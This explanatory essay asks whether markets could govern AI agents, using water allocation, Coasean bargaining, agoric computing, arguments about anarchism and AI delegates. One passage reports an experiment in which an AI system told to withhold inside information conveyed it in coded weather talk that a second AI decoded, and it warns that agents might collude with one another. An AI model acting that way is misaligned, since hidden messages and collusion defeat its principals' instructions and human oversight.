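# Can markets serve as a governance mechanism for artificial agents?

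## What the question asks

The question of whether markets can govern artificial agents spans economics, political philosophy and AI research. It is about whether capable software systems, dealing with one another and with people, could keep order, settle conflicts and pay for shared needs through trades that any party may refuse. Governments do much of this work by issuing orders and punishing those who disobey. Governance here means making, applying and enforcing the terms on which many parties live and deal with one another, whether or not a state does it. An artificial agent is a software system, such as today's AI agents, that pursues goals by acting over many steps with little human direction. Its principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts. Some proposals assume agents not far beyond today's, while others assume superintelligence, meaning an artificial agent, or a system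 of them, far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

### Sharing a river

Suppose a river runs low every summer. Farms upstream irrigate with its water, a factory further down uses it for cooling, and a town near the mouth drinks it. Each has an artificial agent that reads the river gauges, knows roughly what its principal needs and can make binding promises. In a dry year there is not enough water for all of them.

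A ruler would settle the matter by command. For water, the ruler would be an authority, staffed by people or run by a machine, that fixed each user's share and penalised anyone who opened a gate out of turn. Most large irrigation systems already work roughly this way. *Water Allocation Mechanisms*, a World Bank paper by Dinar, Rosegrant and Meinzen-Dick (1997), describes rotation schemes in Pakistan and India in which an agency sets when and where each farmer may take water. State allocation can protect the poor and keep some water for wildlife, and the state is often the only body that reaches every kind of user. Its weakness is enforcement. Users comply mainly because they fear sanctions, and sanctions work only where the authority notices the breach, which is much easier on a main canal than on every ditch that leads off it.

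The users could instead vote. Farmers around Valencia, in Spain, have done something similar for centuries. According to FAO, the United Nations food agency, the farmers on each canal elect one member of a Water Court, which meets every Thursday at noon outside the cathedral to keep the canals running fairly. Cultural Valencia's *Water Court* adds that members must be farmers who own and work their land. Such people know the soil and one another, and as Dinar and colleagues point out, this lets them adapt the rules to local needs that a distant agency would miss. The same closeness makes it hard to deal with a factory, which villagers tend to regard as an outsider. A vote also still ends in a command, so if the farms outnumber everyone else and vote themselves the water, the town has to accept the result.

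In a market, each user would start with a right to a certain amount of water and could sell it. The factory's agent, needing more, would make offers to the farms' agents until one accepted. Australia has run markets of this kind. Water trading in the Murray–Darling Basin grew from informal swaps between neighbouring farmers into a set of markets worth more than A$1.8 billion a year on average, according to the *Murray–Darling Basin water markets inquiry* (2021) by the ACCC, the national competition regulator. Irrigators could buy water in a dry season, or sell it when somebody else valued it more.

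The regulator's other findings give less support to the idea that a market can run itself. Very few rules governed traders' conduct, no specific agency oversaw them, and professional traders and large agribusinesses were best placed to use the market's complexity. The regulator found no evidence that investors had manipulated prices upward in the southern part of the basin, where most of the connected trading happens. But it found that the trading rules took too little account of how much water the river channel could carry, so trades caused congestion and harmed the environment and people not involved in them. Its main remedy was a new public agency with power to enforce new laws on market conduct.

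Two decades earlier, Dinar and colleagues had made the general point that a water market may need a government to allocate the initial rights, write the law for trading them, and build the canals. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that exchange can move water to better uses within a state, but it is no evidence that exchange can replace the state.

### The terms of the argument

Market exchange is a transfer of goods, services or rights that each party may refuse. The libertarian encyclopedia entry *Free Market Economy* makes the usual argument that because anyone can turn down an offer, people accept only offers they believe are in their interest. This argument depends on people's judgment of their own interest, which matters when an agent makes that judgment for them.

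A market trade transfers a property right, which is an enforceable claim to use a thing, keep others from using it and sell it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) contrasts philosophers who, like John Locke, think property exists before any state with those who think the state provides it. If the state provides it, a market without a state needs another way to establish and enforce property rights. *Machine economies* (Hartwich, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) outlines what this could involve for machines: a register of who owns what that every participant can check, limits on who may alter it, and some means of cancelling illegitimate transfers and punishing violations.

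Suppose that a megalitre of water (a million litres) is worth $100 to a farm and $300 to the factory, and the farm's agent sells it to the factory's agent for $200. Each business is then $100 better off. If the trade doesn't affect anyone else, it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that someone gains and nobody loses. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no such improvement is possible. Economists have proved that competitive markets reach Pareto-efficient outcomes under certain conditions that never strictly hold in practice, among them equal access to information, no one-sided bargaining power and no effects on third parties.

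On a river, the condition about third parties often fails. Some of the water that a farm spreads on its fields seeps back into the channel, and the town downstream draws it out. The factory boils the water off instead, so suppose the trade deprives the town of water worth $80. That loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that a deal places on people who are not party to it. The farm and the factory gain $200, which is more than the town loses, so all three could come out ahead if the traders paid the town, say, $100. But the trade is not a Pareto improvement until they do, and nothing in their bargain obliges them to. If the town's loss were $250, the deal would leave the three of them $50 poorer overall, and the farm and the factory would still sign it.

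If the town has a right to the water that seeps back, its agent can withhold consent until somebody pays, and the $250 deal no longer goes through. This kind of private negotiation between those who cause an externality and those who bear it is called Coasean bargaining, after the economist Ronald Coase, whose theorem underlies the case for AI delegates. The obstacle is transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding partners, negotiating, and checking and enforcing a deal. In the example with the $80 loss, the three parties have $120 of net gain to share. If measuring the seepage and drafting the contract costs $150, they will not make the deal.

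Much of the recent interest in the subject comes from this obstacle. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe that AI agents might come to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. If measuring and drafting cost $5 instead of $150, the river deal goes ahead, and perhaps so do many others that nobody has thought worth attempting. The economists also caution that the overall result may be poor even if everyone has good reason to adopt an agent, particularly where agents impose externalities on one another or follow their principals' wishes imperfectly.

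Easier bargaining helps less with public goods, which are goods that one person can use without leaving less for others and that are hard to keep anyone from using. Dinar and colleagues give flood control as an example. Suppose a levee would cost $1 million and prevent $1.5 million of combined damage to the farms, the factory and the town. Each agent, faithfully serving its principal, has reason to hold back and let the others pay. Governments get around this by taxing everyone, but agents restricted to voluntary exchange would have to find another way.

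That restriction is a ban on coercion. As a working definition, coercion is getting someone to act by force or by threatening to violate their rights. Philosophers dispute the definition, and which one we use matters a good deal. For example, a farm's agent might threaten to close a gate and cut off a town's water unless the town pays. Under the working definition, this is extortion if the town owns the water but only a hard bargain if the farm owns it, even though the threat and the town's need for water are the same in both cases.

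Somebody also has to stop a neighbour from stealing water with a pump at night. Many defenders of markets would leave this to a minimal state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. On the river, it would catch the thief and hold the factory to its contract, but it would not set water aside for households that cannot pay or tax anyone for the levee.

Legitimacy is the moral standing to make binding decisions for others, which is a separate matter from deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a common distinction between an authority that people merely obey and one that has the right to rule. Accounts differ on where that right comes from. Locke held that nobody can be subject to another's political power without consenting to it. Joseph Raz, a twentieth-century legal philosopher, held that an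 authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A machine that shared out the river more wisely than any human board might well pass Raz's test, but it would fail Locke's until people consented to it.

Exchange does not avoid the difficulty. Although no one is bound to a trade without agreeing to it, the town never agreed to lose its seepage, and it may never have agreed to the original division of the water either.

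### Different questions under one name

Talk of markets governing artificial agents can refer to three quite different things, and arguments about them easily slide from one to another.

One question is whether prices, contracts and the risk of losing business could keep order among artificial agents. Would the river agents, for example, keep their promises and leave one another's gates alone? People have some experience with machines that trade, but not with agents this capable. Hartwich and colleagues note that trading algorithms account for most of the volume on several financial exchanges. However, people write and enforce the rules of those exchanges.

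Another reading of the question is about governing people through exchange. In this case the farms and the town may have no agents. A superintelligent system controls the dams and gets everyone to cooperate only by making offers, paying farmers to leave fields dry and selling flood protection by subscription. The issue is then whether such a system could govern people without ever commanding them, and whether they would have reason to accept it.

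The last is bargaining by delegates, in which agents acting for the farms, the factory and the town negotiate a settlement among themselves, which makes some of the water authority's work unnecessary. Hartwich and colleagues describe a field study of a more modest arrangement, a local electricity market in which households set limits and an automatic auction matched them with neighbours who had solar power to sell. The households had said they would pay extra for green electricity, but their bids never reflected this. A delegate acting for such a household would have to decide whether to rely on its stated preference or its bids.

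An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. Machines might deal honestly with each other and still leave the town without water. Delegates might handle thousands of small disputes very well under human law, but we would learn little from that about a superintelligence that owned the dams. Hartwich and colleagues similarly distinguish who trades from who enforces the rules, and they think the most remains unknown about enforcement by machines. The later sections note which of the three questions the holders of each view are trying to answer.

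### Why the question has become practical

Until recently all this was a thought experiment, but agents can now carry out tasks with many steps and bargain on people's behalf. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Google's Deep Research, which searches the web repeatedly, weighs what it finds and assembles a report without a person checking each stage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial from December 2025 in which agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human intervened once trading had begun. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading with colleagues for low stakes, so the trial is little more than evidence that such bargaining is possible.

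Agents are also starting to make payments. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026), which draws on research the company funded, counts about 109.6 million machine-to-machine payments over one open protocol between May 2025 and 21 April 2026. They totaled roughly $15 million, or about 14 cents each. Visa also concedes that nobody has settled who should answer for an agent's bad purchase: the person who gave it the task, the platform that ran it, the developer of the model or the merchant.

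Companies still keep a person involved when consumers' own money is at stake. Media News' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) explains that OpenAI launched a wallet for its ChatGPT agents in the United States on 13 November 2026, but that the user has to confirm every purchase. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) quotes Mastercard's chief executive, who said on the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that the market was in its "early days", with volumes growing weekly but not yet significant. These developments mean that software can now perform the basic operations of a market, which are finding a partner, agreeing a price and paying, but they do not amount to governance.

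### Where the views part

There are four competing views on this. Some hold that sufficiently capable agents could govern by voluntary exchange alone. Others would have AI delegates bargain on people's behalf inside a limited state that keeps the peace and enforces the deals. A third group values markets but wants democratic government to set their limits and correct their results. A fourth objects on political and moral grounds to handing governance to machines at all, however well they might do it. The four groups disagree about what a ban on coercion forbids and who would enforce it, whether powerful agents would keep trading when they could take what they want, and how much bargaining can settle when a deal harms outsiders or everyone needs a shared good such as a levee. They also disagree about how to interpret the early record of AI agents in markets and what is owed to people who have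 little to trade.

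## The case for governing by voluntary exchange alone

The most ambitious of the four views is that capable agents need rules against force and theft and can settle everything else by trading. Its earliest detailed version, Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988), was about ordinary computer programs. It proposed "agoric open systems", named after the agora, the marketplace of an ancient Greek city. Pieces of software would own storage space and processor time, sell services to one another and earn royalties for the people who wrote them. Miller and Drexler wanted to keep order among machines rather than govern people, but they expected this market to join the human one and thought programs might one day hire people.

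### Property rights inside a computer

The proposal grew out of a practical problem with large programs. When many routines share the same data, one can change a number that another relies on and make the program fail in a way nobody foresaw. Programmers responded by dividing software into objects, which are self-contained pieces of software ranging from short routines to large databases. An object's data is private, and other objects can affect it only by sending it messages. This separation is called encapsulation. Miller and Drexler wrote that with it, "computer science has reinvented the notion of property rights".

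Encapsulation prevents theft by giving objects no way to read each other's contents. Suppose one object holds a valuable customer list, and a rival firm's object would profit from having it. The rival can only send a message asking for the list, and to do that it needs a reference to the list's holder, which serves as both an address and a permission. It can get the reference only from its creator when it is made, in a message from another object that already has it, or by creating the holder itself. A program cannot guess a reference the way it might guess a memory address. Even if the rival has a reference, the holder can refuse its request or name a price.

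Engineers call this arrangement capability security. Miller and Drexler wanted to extend it to resources, so that a block of memory or a slice of processor time would also have an owner and would change hands only when the owner released it. Banks that both parties trusted would keep accounts and confirm payments. Ordinary law punishes a burglar after the break-in, if the police catch him, but a capability system has no operation for taking a resource without its owner's consent. Miller and Drexler called such rules "genuine constraints" and thought they would allow forms of organisation that human societies can only approximate.

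The guarantee covers only the objects that run on top of the system enforcing it. Code that runs underneath can ignore every rule and, in the paper's words, "wreak havoc" on the objects above. So can anyone with physical access to the machine, which is why the paper also describes sealed boxes that erase their own memory when someone tampers with them. Whoever controls the lowest layer of the computer has much the same power over the objects as a government has over its territory. This causes little trouble when the controller is a firm subject to ordinary law, but it is a serious gap if the agents are supposed to govern without such law.

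Encapsulation doesn't prevent fraud either, since an object can take the money and deliver rubbish. Miller and Drexler relied on reputation instead. A blacklist fails if a cheat can easily return under a new name, so they expected traders to look for partners with good records. A newcomer without a record could post a bond that it would lose if it performed badly, but then both sides would have to choose a third party they trust to hold the bond and judge the performance.

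### Bidding for processor time

A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), describes how objects might buy what they need. Processor time is sold in short slices. Before each slice, a software auctioneer compares sealed bids, gives the slice to the highest bidder and charges it the second-highest bid. If a video call bids 9 units, a spreadsheet 5 and a backup program 1, the call gets the slice and pays 5.

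Charging the winner the second-highest bid gives each bidder a reason to bid exactly what the slice is worth to it. Suppose the slice is worth 9 to the call. If the call bids 4 and a rival bids 5, the call loses a slice it could have had for 5. If the call bids 12, the result changes only when a rival bids between 9 and 12, and then the call pays more than the slice is worth.

However, the backup program needs the processor even to raise its bid, so it will never run while the price stays above 1. Drexler and Miller compared this to trying "to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". Their solution was to have bids rise automatically, so that a bid equals its starting value plus a chosen rate multiplied by the time it has waited. If the backup's bid starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every slice, it reaches 10 after nine slices. That beats the call's bid of 9, so the backup runs and pays 9.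 Any program with enough money eventually gets its turn, provided that prices do not rise without limit, but a program without enough money may wait forever.

Round-robin scheduling, a simpler rule, gives every running program an equal turn, so four programs get a quarter of the processor each. But if one of them launches six copies of itself, that program and its copies get 70 per cent of the processor, and each of the others drops to 10 per cent. When slices of processor time have owners, every copy has to pay for its own time, so copying gains nothing by itself. A vote among artificial agents would have the same weakness as round-robin scheduling, because an agent that can copy itself can manufacture a majority. The 1988 papers do not make this comparison, but it is one of the better reasons to prefer prices to voting among machines.

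Landlords charge objects rent for the storage they occupy, and objects cover the rent by charging the other objects that use them. When an object cannot pay, the landlord deletes it. Drexler and Miller showed that this solves a problem that had been awkward to solve by central direction. Objects on several companies' machines may refer to one another in a ring, so that each appears to be in use although nobody needs any of them. To detect the ring, the companies would have to gather the objects on one machine, exposing their contents to a firm they may not trust. When objects pay rent, the ring takes in no money from outside, so it eventually runs out and is deleted without any company having to trust another or take its orders.

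But under the same scheme, when several clients need one object kept in storage, each would like the others to pay the fee, as the two authors pointed out, so the levee problem arises even inside a computer. They could accept deletion for non-payment because simple programs, unlike human tenants, have no moral claim to freedom or dignity. They also noted that activity inside a computer need not pollute or otherwise affect objects that have not agreed to it, whereas nearly every use of a river's water has such effects. A computer is about the most favourable place possible for government by exchange, so success there would be weak evidence about the world outside.

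### Why the idea found little use

Miller and Drexler wrote that nobody had yet built an agoric system, and they tried to explain why. Better programming tools had allowed one person, or a small team who trusted each other, to manage ever larger programs, so few people felt the need for a market. In a small system, accounting and haggling use more resources than they save. The big research networks of the day belonged to universities and governments, where people shared useful software for reputation.

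The need to negotiate permanently limits how far exchange can replace command. In 1937 Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets coordinate so well, and answered that giving an instruction often costs less than negotiating a deal. Miller and Drexler expected the same among programs, and predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". So even the inventors of this approach expected exchange to connect units that ran on command internally, rather than to replace command everywhere.

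Engineers later built markets for computing power. *Tycoon*, by Lai, Huberman and Fine at HP Labs, presents a market for clusters of shared computers and reports promising early results on speed, fairness and the incentive to bid honestly. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, by Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025), describes an auction at Google in which users bid for long-term quotas of computing resources. These systems are evidence that auctions can divide up scarce machines. But Google owned the machines and set the rules of its auction. The auction is therefore a management tool inside a firm, in Coase's sense, and provides little evidence about whether traders can do without an authority above them.

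### Agents whose goals need not match ours

Decades after the agoric papers, Miller applied the same thinking to machines far more capable than people in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written with Peterson and Duettmann. They objected to a plan they associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, to make a single superintelligence safe by giving it the right goals. Its designers would have to work out what people ultimately want, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years, and do so before the technology arrived. Even if the designers succeeded, the best result would be a benevolent dictator. Following Karl Popper, Miller and his colleagues held that political philosophy made progress when it stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler.

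They proposed building on civilisation, which they argued is already a superintelligence because people, firms and machines that make requests of one another can together solve problems far beyond any individual. Civilisation has no overall goal, but to the extent that people deal with one another voluntarily, it tends to move, imperfectly, through Pareto improvements. They thought new artificial agents should join as participants serving many different owners and ends, and that nobody should build one to take charge.

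Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the chapter on artificial intelligences in *Gaming the Future*, argues that if these agents can get resources only from others who agree to part with them, "we need not worry about their goal structure". The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had suggested that almost any advanced agent, whatever its final goals, will want to go on existing and to acquire resources. These drives are dangerous in an agent that can seize what it wants, but they give an agent that needs others' consent a reason to offer something in return.

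A variation on Bostrom's best-known example shows how this is supposed to work. Bostrom imagined a machine that cares only about making paperclips and converts most of the solar system, including people, into paperclips. Suppose instead that the machine has to buy its wire, so it must first earn money by doing something that people or other agents will pay for, such as designing bridges. The machine still cares only about paperclips, but its customers get bridges. This arrangement requires only that someone prevent the machine from taking wire without paying. Nobody has to define human values or look inside the machine to check that it shares them.

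One advantage of governing by voluntary exchange alone is that a rule against taking is much easier to write down than a full account of what is good for people. Foresight Institute adds that it would remove one reason for war. A government that believes a rival is about to build a system able to take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if that belief is wrong, but nobody would have that reason in a world of many modest agents. The view therefore does not support a superintelligence that owns every dam on the river and governs by making offers, since such a system is close to the single dominant agent that the view's holders most want to avoid.

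### The conditions that the argument needs

Proponents of this view acknowledge that it depends on conditions, the most important of which is the size of the agents. Foresight Institute argues that a small agent has an interest in sticking to trade because it depends on others' work and expects them to stick to trade too. Once an agent grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger, this shared expectation can collapse. For example, an agent with 1 per cent of all resources would face 99 times its own strength if everyone else united against it. An agent with 45 per cent would face only about 1.2 times its own, and the others might well fail to unite.

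Many small agents that act together amount to one big one, so counting agents is not enough to establish that none is too large. The institute's own chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues that supports this worry. An AI system received unfavourable inside information about Microsoft and an instruction not to reveal it, but was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers found this cryptic, but a second AI system decoded the warning and based its investment advice on it. The chapter also discusses agents that can read each other's source code and so make promises that people could not match, and warns that they might cooperate with one another better than with us. The condition therefore has to apply to coalitions, and outsiders may be unable to see one forming.

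Secure computers are the other main condition. Peterson and colleagues stress that a mathematical proof of security does not depend on how clever the attacker is. If a program provably cannot read another program's memory, a superintelligence running as that program cannot do it either. Their best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and also withstood a full-scale simulated attack. But the proof holds only if the hardware behaves as its designers described, and a manufacturer could hide a trapdoor in the chip. Peterson and colleagues estimated that using hardware trustworthy enough to rule this out would reduce performance at least tenfold. They also thought that the software industry rarely adopts a security measure that slows computers by even 3 per cent.

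A faulty program can also run on a network whose own code is correct. The same paper describes the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. Hackers used a known bug to take about $60 million worth of its currency. The underlying network had worked as designed, so the hackers could keep the money on the principle that "code is law". Ethereum's community instead changed the software to create a version of the network in which the theft had never happened. Peterson and colleagues called this a terrible precedent. It is also useful evidence, because when the automatic rules produced a result that most participants could not accept, they overrode the rules by collective decision rather than trying to buy the money back.

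Computers are only part of the problem, since agents can also act on the physical world through machines and people. Against physical attack, Peterson and her colleagues propose an "active shield", a network of defensive devices that watch one another and act at once against any that misbehave. They write that it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force, enforcing rules of voluntarism". Philosophers commonly define a state as a body that claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force and has the power to keep it. Peterson and her colleagues would reply that no single institution controls the shield, that its design is open to inspection and that all parties switch it on together. Those are good features, but a system that has them is still a minimal state, if a well-designed one. Robert Nozick reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, that a state would emerge from private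 protection. Peterson and her colleagues also admit that whoever finished such a system first would be tempted to strike before the others were ready, and that they have no simple answer to this.

These proponents also cite history. Large corporations and nations are already more capable than any individual, they argue, and civilisation has survived their dealings with one another. But corporations trade under laws that governments enforce, and nations have often fought. The proponents' favourite model of restraint, the United States Constitution, divides and limits the power to command without abolishing it. Their examples show that many powerful bodies can coexist when something, in most cases a state, holds each of them in check.

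Peterson and colleagues accept that people can benefit from exchange only if they have something to offer. They expect human skills to lose most of their value, so they propose giving everyone a share of the unclaimed resources in space. Foresight Institute adds that people may still gain by specialising where they have a comparative advantage.

### Would perfectly just people need a state?

Political philosophers have argued about exchange without a state for much longer than engineers have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017), political anarchists regard the state's centralised monopoly of coercion as illegitimate. The usual objection is that people are not good enough to live without a state. In *Why not anarchism?*, Brennan and Freiman (2022) accept this about actual people but argue that it concedes the main point, because if only our moral failings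 make the state necessary, a fully just society would not have one.

Brennan and Freiman adapt an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, a camping trip where nobody is in charge. The campers lend one another fishing rods, share the chores, and respect one another's belongings, although they could steal with little risk. Then one camper, Sylvia, says she can't rely on goodwill and demands that somebody enforce the rules. Harry and Leslie take up sharp sticks and require regular payment. Some apples go missing, the owner accuses a fellow camper on weak evidence, and factions start to compete for the sticks. The camp now has something like a state, and Brennan and Freiman argue that it has one only because the campers began to behave badly.

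John Rawls thought that even people who are just would need enforcement, to assure them that others will do their part. A Virginian might gladly pay extra for a cleaner car if Arizonans did the same, but she cannot see whether they do, so nobody pays. Brennan and Freiman reply with a contract that removes most of the risk. Everyone pledges $100 towards a project that needs $100,000. If the pledges fall short, each contributor gets the $100 back plus a $10 bonus. Someone who expects the pledges to fall short should pledge in order to collect the bonus, and someone whose pledge would decide whether the target is met should pledge in order to get the project. In a large group, someone may still hold back because she believes others will reach the target without her. Brennan and Freiman answer that just people do not want to live off others' contributions. In that case the contract depends on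 the contributors' good character as well as on its design.

Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, raised a different objection. He argued that even angels would need government because they can disagree, contrary to James Madison's claim that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Angels may share a moral principle but disagree about how far it extends or what it implies in a particular case. On the river, one angel might sincerely believe that the last water of a dry summer belongs to the wildlife in the wetland, and another that it belongs to the town's children. Neither is selfish, and each may care more about the outcome than about avoiding a quarrel.

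Kavka borrowed a model from the biologist Richard Dawkins to see where such quarrels lead. In Kavka's version, angels are compromisers, uncompromisers or avengers. The avengers correspond to the animals in Dawkins's model that hold grudges against cheats. Newcomers copy whoever has done well. Kavka thought that uncompromisers and avengers might alternate in dominating the population over the very long run. When uncompromisers dominate, disputes can go unsettled even though nobody has done anything wrong.

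The natural answer is that angels would agree to binding arbitration. Kavka replied that an angel who ranks something above agreement will either refuse to promise obedience to the arbitrator or break the promise when the stakes are high enough, and that forcing the angel to comply amounts to government. Brennan and Freiman think that a truly just person would recognise a duty to settle disputes peacefully, and they point out that private arbitration works even among today's flawed people. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, adds that Kavka needs an odd combination of assumptions, namely that it is permissible for the angels to fight, that it is also permissible for others to stop them, and that creating a state is the best way to do so.

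Much of this dispute depends on what "morally perfect" includes. If a morally perfect person always accepts the result of a fair procedure, even a result she believes is seriously wrong, then Brennan and Freiman are right almost by definition. If moral perfection sometimes requires her to resist such a result, Kavka's problem remains.

People also need common rules where morality is silent, but this kind of coordination rarely requires coercion. Rogers argues in *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil* that even people of perfect goodwill need civil authority, because no moral truth tells us which side of the road to drive on and someone has to settle it. But once most drivers keep left, everyone else wants to keep left too and nobody has to force them, which weakens his argument. Software has long coordinated in a similar way. Miller and Drexler mention a Xerox network in which two machines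 compared the versions of a protocol that each supported, used the latest one they had in common, and stopped communicating if there was none.

### Why ability cannot stand in for justice

Superintelligence alone is a poor reason to extend the case for ideal anarchism to artificial agents. The extension is also an inference, since Brennan, Freiman and Kavka wrote about people, and the Foresight argument does not rely on ideal anarchism. The campers leave one another's apples alone because they are just, not because they are clever. An agent's capability is its skill at reaching its goals, whatever they are, so a more capable agent with no regard for justice would be better at noticing when it could take an apple unobserved. Similarly, a just contributor to the $100 pledge gives without working out whether the others would reach the target anyway, whereas an agent that serves only its principal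 would work it out, and greater capability would make its estimate more accurate.

The technical and philosophical arguments for exchange alone do not strengthen each other, because they rely on different assumptions. Foresight Institute lets agents have almost any goals but relies on barriers they cannot cross, while Brennan and Freiman rely on everyone's good motives instead of barriers. Neither argument covers an agent with indifferent motives that can sometimes get past the barriers. Proposals to give AI systems property rights are meant to cover this case through self-interest, since the systems would have something to lose by breaking the rules.

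Defenders of exchange can point to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, which argues that if people are too unjust to provide public goods voluntarily, we should expect a state run by those same people to be unjust too. The same reasoning applies to a state that relies on unreliable machines. But the two arrangements still differ, because a constitution can set officials against one another so that no single official has to be good. The Foresight work praises Madison for this idea, but the idea supports carefully divided power over others, which exchange alone does not provide.

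More capable agents would have less trouble with some of these difficulties. If they could inspect one another's code, they might get the assurance that Rawls thought only enforcement could give, and better forecasts would end some disagreements about facts. Moral disagreement is harder to remove, and delegation could make it worse. A person arguing over the river can change her mind or give way to keep the peace. But if the farm has told its agent never to release the wetland's water, the agent is what Kavka called an uncompromiser, and it would not be allowed to settle however intelligent it was.

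## The case for AI delegates that bargain within a limited state

A more modest proposal is to keep the state and give every person an AI delegate to bargain for them within it. Séb Krier makes the fullest case for this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He is mainly interested in how delegates could settle disputes between people, rather than in how machines would keep order among themselves.

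Krier starts from the fact that almost everything people do affects somebody else. Governments respond with general rules such as noise limits, zoning and traffic bans. He considers these blunt because officials cannot know how much each person minds the noise or needs the trip. The people affected know this, but transaction costs usually exceed what the dispute is worth. He thinks AI agents could lower those costs enough for private deals to replace many of the rules.

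### An advocate for every person

Each person's agent would learn through long use what that person cares about, for instance that loud music is tolerable on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, and would negotiate continuously with other people's agents. In one of Krier's examples, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent asks a high price to let diesel trucks onto the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour. If the detour costs $3 and the households on the street ask $2 between them, the truck pays and drives through. If they ask $5, it takes the detour. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agent drops the price to zero. A ban would block the truck however much the detour cost, while an open street would let it through without compensating the family.

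Companies' rules could become more flexible too. An airline serves nuts to everyone because it cannot tell a life-threatening allergy from a mild one, and it fears thousands of requests it cannot check. Krier thinks passengers' agents could convey how serious each need is, although that depends on the agents reporting it truthfully.

Disputes with many parties need extra rules. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, a single homeowner could demand a fortune for consenting. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says members have no reason to inflate their figures because all receive the same payment, though the member with the highest minimum might still push that payment up. He therefore proposes that anyone who claims their home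 is worth $10 million in order to block the building must pay tax on that valuation. A group that vetoes the project must also compensate the people harmed by the veto, such as tenants who keep paying higher rents.

These additions make the scheme less like market exchange, because a homeowner who refuses an offer now owes money. Krier says the clubs can be voluntary, but people who plan to hold out are very unlikely to agree to the fee, so someone must have the power to impose it.

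He also wants some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, to go to a vote in which everyone counts equally, with agents taking part for their principals. But the dispute over the ugly building is also about the character of a neighbourhood, and he settles it by price. Someone has to decide which disputes go to the market and which to a vote, and neighbours who would win under one and lose under the other are unlikely to settle that by bargaining.

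### The Coase theorem and a factory's smoke

The proposal's economic basis is the Coase theorem. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), private bargaining can reach the best outcome for the parties as a group if property rights are well defined and transaction costs are low enough. The parties also need to know enough about one another's costs to find a deal, and someone has to enforce it. A stronger version adds that the parties will reach the same outcome whoever holds the right at the start, provided that their wealth does not affect what they offer or accept.

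Suppose a factory gains 100 by running, and its smoke costs ten neighbours 15 each, or 150 in all. A filter that costs 60 would remove the harm. Without the filter, the factory and its neighbours are together 50 worse off than if the factory stood idle. With it they are 40 better off, so the filter adds 90 to the total.

If the factory holds the right to pollute, it will fit the filter for any payment above 60, and the neighbours together would pay up to 150. If each of the ten neighbours pays 10, the factory collects 100, spends 60 on the filter and ends up with 140, while each neighbour loses 10 instead of 15. But somebody has to approach all the neighbours, agree on their shares and write the contract. If this costs 10 per neighbour, the total of 100 exceeds the 90 to be gained, and the smoke continues. If agents reduce the cost to 1 per neighbour, the total falls to 10 and the deal goes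 ahead.

If instead the neighbours hold a right to clean air, the factory could close and earn nothing, or buy their consent for at least 150, which is more than it gains by running. Its best choice is to fit the filter and keep 40. When bargaining is cheap, the factory therefore fits the filter whoever holds the right, but the side without the right pays for it.

If the government gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory can comply by fitting the filter without any bargaining, so the neighbours get the filter even when bargaining is expensive. Cheap bargaining matters most when the law has given the right to the wrong side. Suppose the smoke costs each neighbour only 4, or 40 in all. The filter is no longer worth its price of 60, but a factory facing a clean-air right will fit it anyway unless it can buy the neighbours' consent to the smoke. Buying consent saves 20 in total,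 which covers bargaining costs of 10 but not of 100. This is the strongest part of Krier's argument, because lawmakers have to write one rule for many factories, and agents could correct it by bargaining where it fits badly.

Krier admits that who holds the right at the start can affect the outcome as well as who pays. A poor farmer may sell a right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash now. If the neighbours in the factory example could raise only 5 each, they would offer 50 in total, and the factory would not fit the filter even though its smoke did them far more than 50 in harm. People also tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and Krier leaves open whether an agent should correct this tendency or respect it.

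Cheap bargaining is also not always enough. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers giving every worker an agent to bargain over automation, in a model where each firm's automation harms other firms. A deal between a firm and its own workers leaves out the other firms it harms. The firms could negotiate with each other instead, but each gains by automating no matter what the others do, so a pact among many of them fails even if negotiating is free. Coase himself accepted that private bargaining fails when the numbers are large. A court could enforce a pact that firms had signed, but each firm would do best by staying out while the others signed.

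### What stays with the state

Krier rejects anarchism as firmly as central planning. The state would still define and enforce property rights, contracts, criminal law and constitutional rights. If a delivery company agrees to pay for using a street and then refuses, for example, a court must make it pay. The state would also forbid some activities outright, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. Someone who intends to do this isn't interested in bargaining, and no payment could compensate everyone who might die.

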